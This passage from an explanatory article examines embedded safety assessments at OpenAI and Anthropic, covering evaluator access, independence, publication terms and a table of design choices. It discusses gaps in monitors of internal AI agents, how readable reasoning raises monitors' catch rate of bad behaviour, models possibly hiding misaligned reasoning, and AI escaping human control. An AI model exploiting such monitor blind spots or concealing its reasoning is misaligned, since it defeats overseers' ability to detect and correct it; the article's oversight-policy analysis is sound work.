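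Under the most unusual term, Apollo may publish something an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish that. If the logs are unavailable and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule prevents an evaluator from publishing one person's mistake as a finding. But asking OpenAI to confirm a claim may reveal what an employee said and discourage staff from speaking openly.

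### Does OpenAI's programme meet its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the four assessors in OpenAI's program have very narrow access and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees help evaluators notice what they have overlooked. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

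Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but sees the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's work closely resembles a contractor's, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The work may well make models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check.

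OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list, and there is a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

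OpenAI's reasons justify starting small, but the programme is not what Altman promised. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. An ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to a colleague. The fairest time to judge the programme will be early 2027, when Transluce hopes to begin its fuller assessment and Apollo's four months will be nearing their end or over. The pilot will have been a first step if OpenAI has by then approved more staff and widened the range of documents, but the critics will have been right if it has merely renewed the same terms.

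### Is a willing evaluator enough?

Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to the promised access, but Gyges argues that METR still could not be a real check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if the staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

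The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. METR's November findings show that it will disagree with Anthropic in public, and it has raised commitments of around $71 million, which should help with staffing. But METR would still have to leave if Anthropic asked it to, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that many people now want outsiders to "verify" or "audit" developers' safety, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough to prove or disprove. An accountant can sign off a company's books without publishing every receipt because accountants agree on how to read them. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so their conclusions rest heavily on judgement, and other researchers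 need to see the evidence to challenge them. On this view, Anthropic's redactions in November were a larger loss than they would be in a field with agreed methods.

### Designing an assessment

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, identifies seven choices that a developer and an evaluator should settle before they start.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
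| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can reach, alignment | At least all of these |
| Sources of information | Systems, staff, documents | Access on a par with employees who do similar work; reasons for any refusal |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible, continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | At the developer's discretion, at regular intervals, after particular events, unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
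| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree them in advance |
| Publication | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Serious concerns | No procedure, or escalation to a senior employee, the board or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; government in the most serious cases as the practice matures |

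Continuous access matters because the systems change often. A developer may give its agents new tools or reroute their activity to a different monitor, so a finding from a three-week evaluation in March could be wrong by summer. OpenAI's fixed pilots are a reasonable way to learn, but a gap of several months between them would leave the newest models unexamined when staff start using them.

Evaluators should ask which activities a developer's monitors miss, as well as how many. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. If agents carry out ten million sessions a month, 0.1% is still 10,000 sessions, and it matters whether those include the most dangerous work.

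An evaluator should also check what information the monitors receive. METR found that access to an agent's reasoning raised the average share of bad behaviour that monitors caught from 52% to 80%. If a developer changed its models so that less of their reasoning was readable, it could lose much of this benefit without changing the monitors.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter sets minimum conditions for such work. It calls for evaluators to be independent and protected from retaliation, and for developers to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators would have the same access as highly privileged employees, speak candidly with staff one to one, and have unfiltered contact with the board. Developers could redact information only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons, such as security or privacy.

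OpenAI meets some of these conditions. It chose four organisations, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the board's committee. But requiring prior approval for contact with staff is hard to reconcile with candid conversation, and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models goes well beyond a time-limited redaction. Anthropic's access seems closer to meeting the conditions. Whether its redactions comply depends partly on whether it lifts them once the information is no longer sensitive, so an evaluator should ask for an expiry date on each one.

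Developers also have reason to worry that an evaluator in the building may overhear plans unrelated to the assessment and later take a job with a competitor. A developer can provide separate rooms and company laptops, and require a cooling-off period before evaluators join a rival. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

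Legal risk is harder to remove because a court could demand an AI evaluator's notes, just as a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The contract can require the evaluator to warn the developer of such a demand and ask the court to keep the material confidential, but the court may refuse.

### What it can replace before a release

An embedded team that already works with earlier checkpoints could do much of the preparation for a pre-release test before the developer freezes the final one. In the 20-day plan for a testing window, the evaluator spends eight days on this preparation, which covers connection, trial runs and elicitation. Doing most of it early could shorten the window to about 12 days for the main runs, checking and reporting, or allow a longer series of runs in the full 20 days.

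The team could also replace some of the developer's assurances with evidence. METR had to accept OpenAI's word that it had not put direct pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning. An evaluator with access to training records could check. It could also notice sooner, as METR did at Anthropic, when progress speeds up and a six-month bound on a developer's models is no longer safe.

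The safeguards on the final product still need a separate test, because the filters, router and system prompt may not be ready until shortly before launch. Finding ways around them takes many attackers with different ideas, so six people inside the company can't replace a contest with 100,000 attempts. The final checkpoint also needs its own evaluation runs.

OpenAI's first assessments are about alignment and monitoring, so they would not measure how much a model helps with biological weapons. Specialists such as SecureBio would still have to test that, and government institutes would bring secret intelligence that an embedded nonprofit lacks. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to share its assumptions. Occasional tests by people who have never worked there would help guard against this.

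Both kinds of work need the same small group of experts. A METR researcher who spends the autumn at Anthropic can't prepare a test of Google's next model at the same time. Until there are more qualified evaluators, developers and funders should be careful that studying two companies more deeply doesn't make the tests of all the others shallower.

Embedded assessment provides no direct evidence about a developer that does not take part. Evaluators can test its models once they are public, and the European Commission can demand access to a model on the EU market, but outsiders will usually learn about its internal agents only after something goes wrong. Some of these companies might agree to share information under the Frontier Risk Report's lighter method, which did not require participants to host anyone.

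A voluntary system can put participants at a disadvantage. A company that invites evaluators may have its faulty monitors exposed in a public report, while a competitor that declines evaluation avoids the embarrassment and legal risk even if its monitors are worse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that this could make developers less willing to take part or to allow deep access. Customers, investors and governments can reduce the disadvantage by treating a company's refusal to be examined as a reason for concern, and by not punishing a participant merely because its evaluators found problems.
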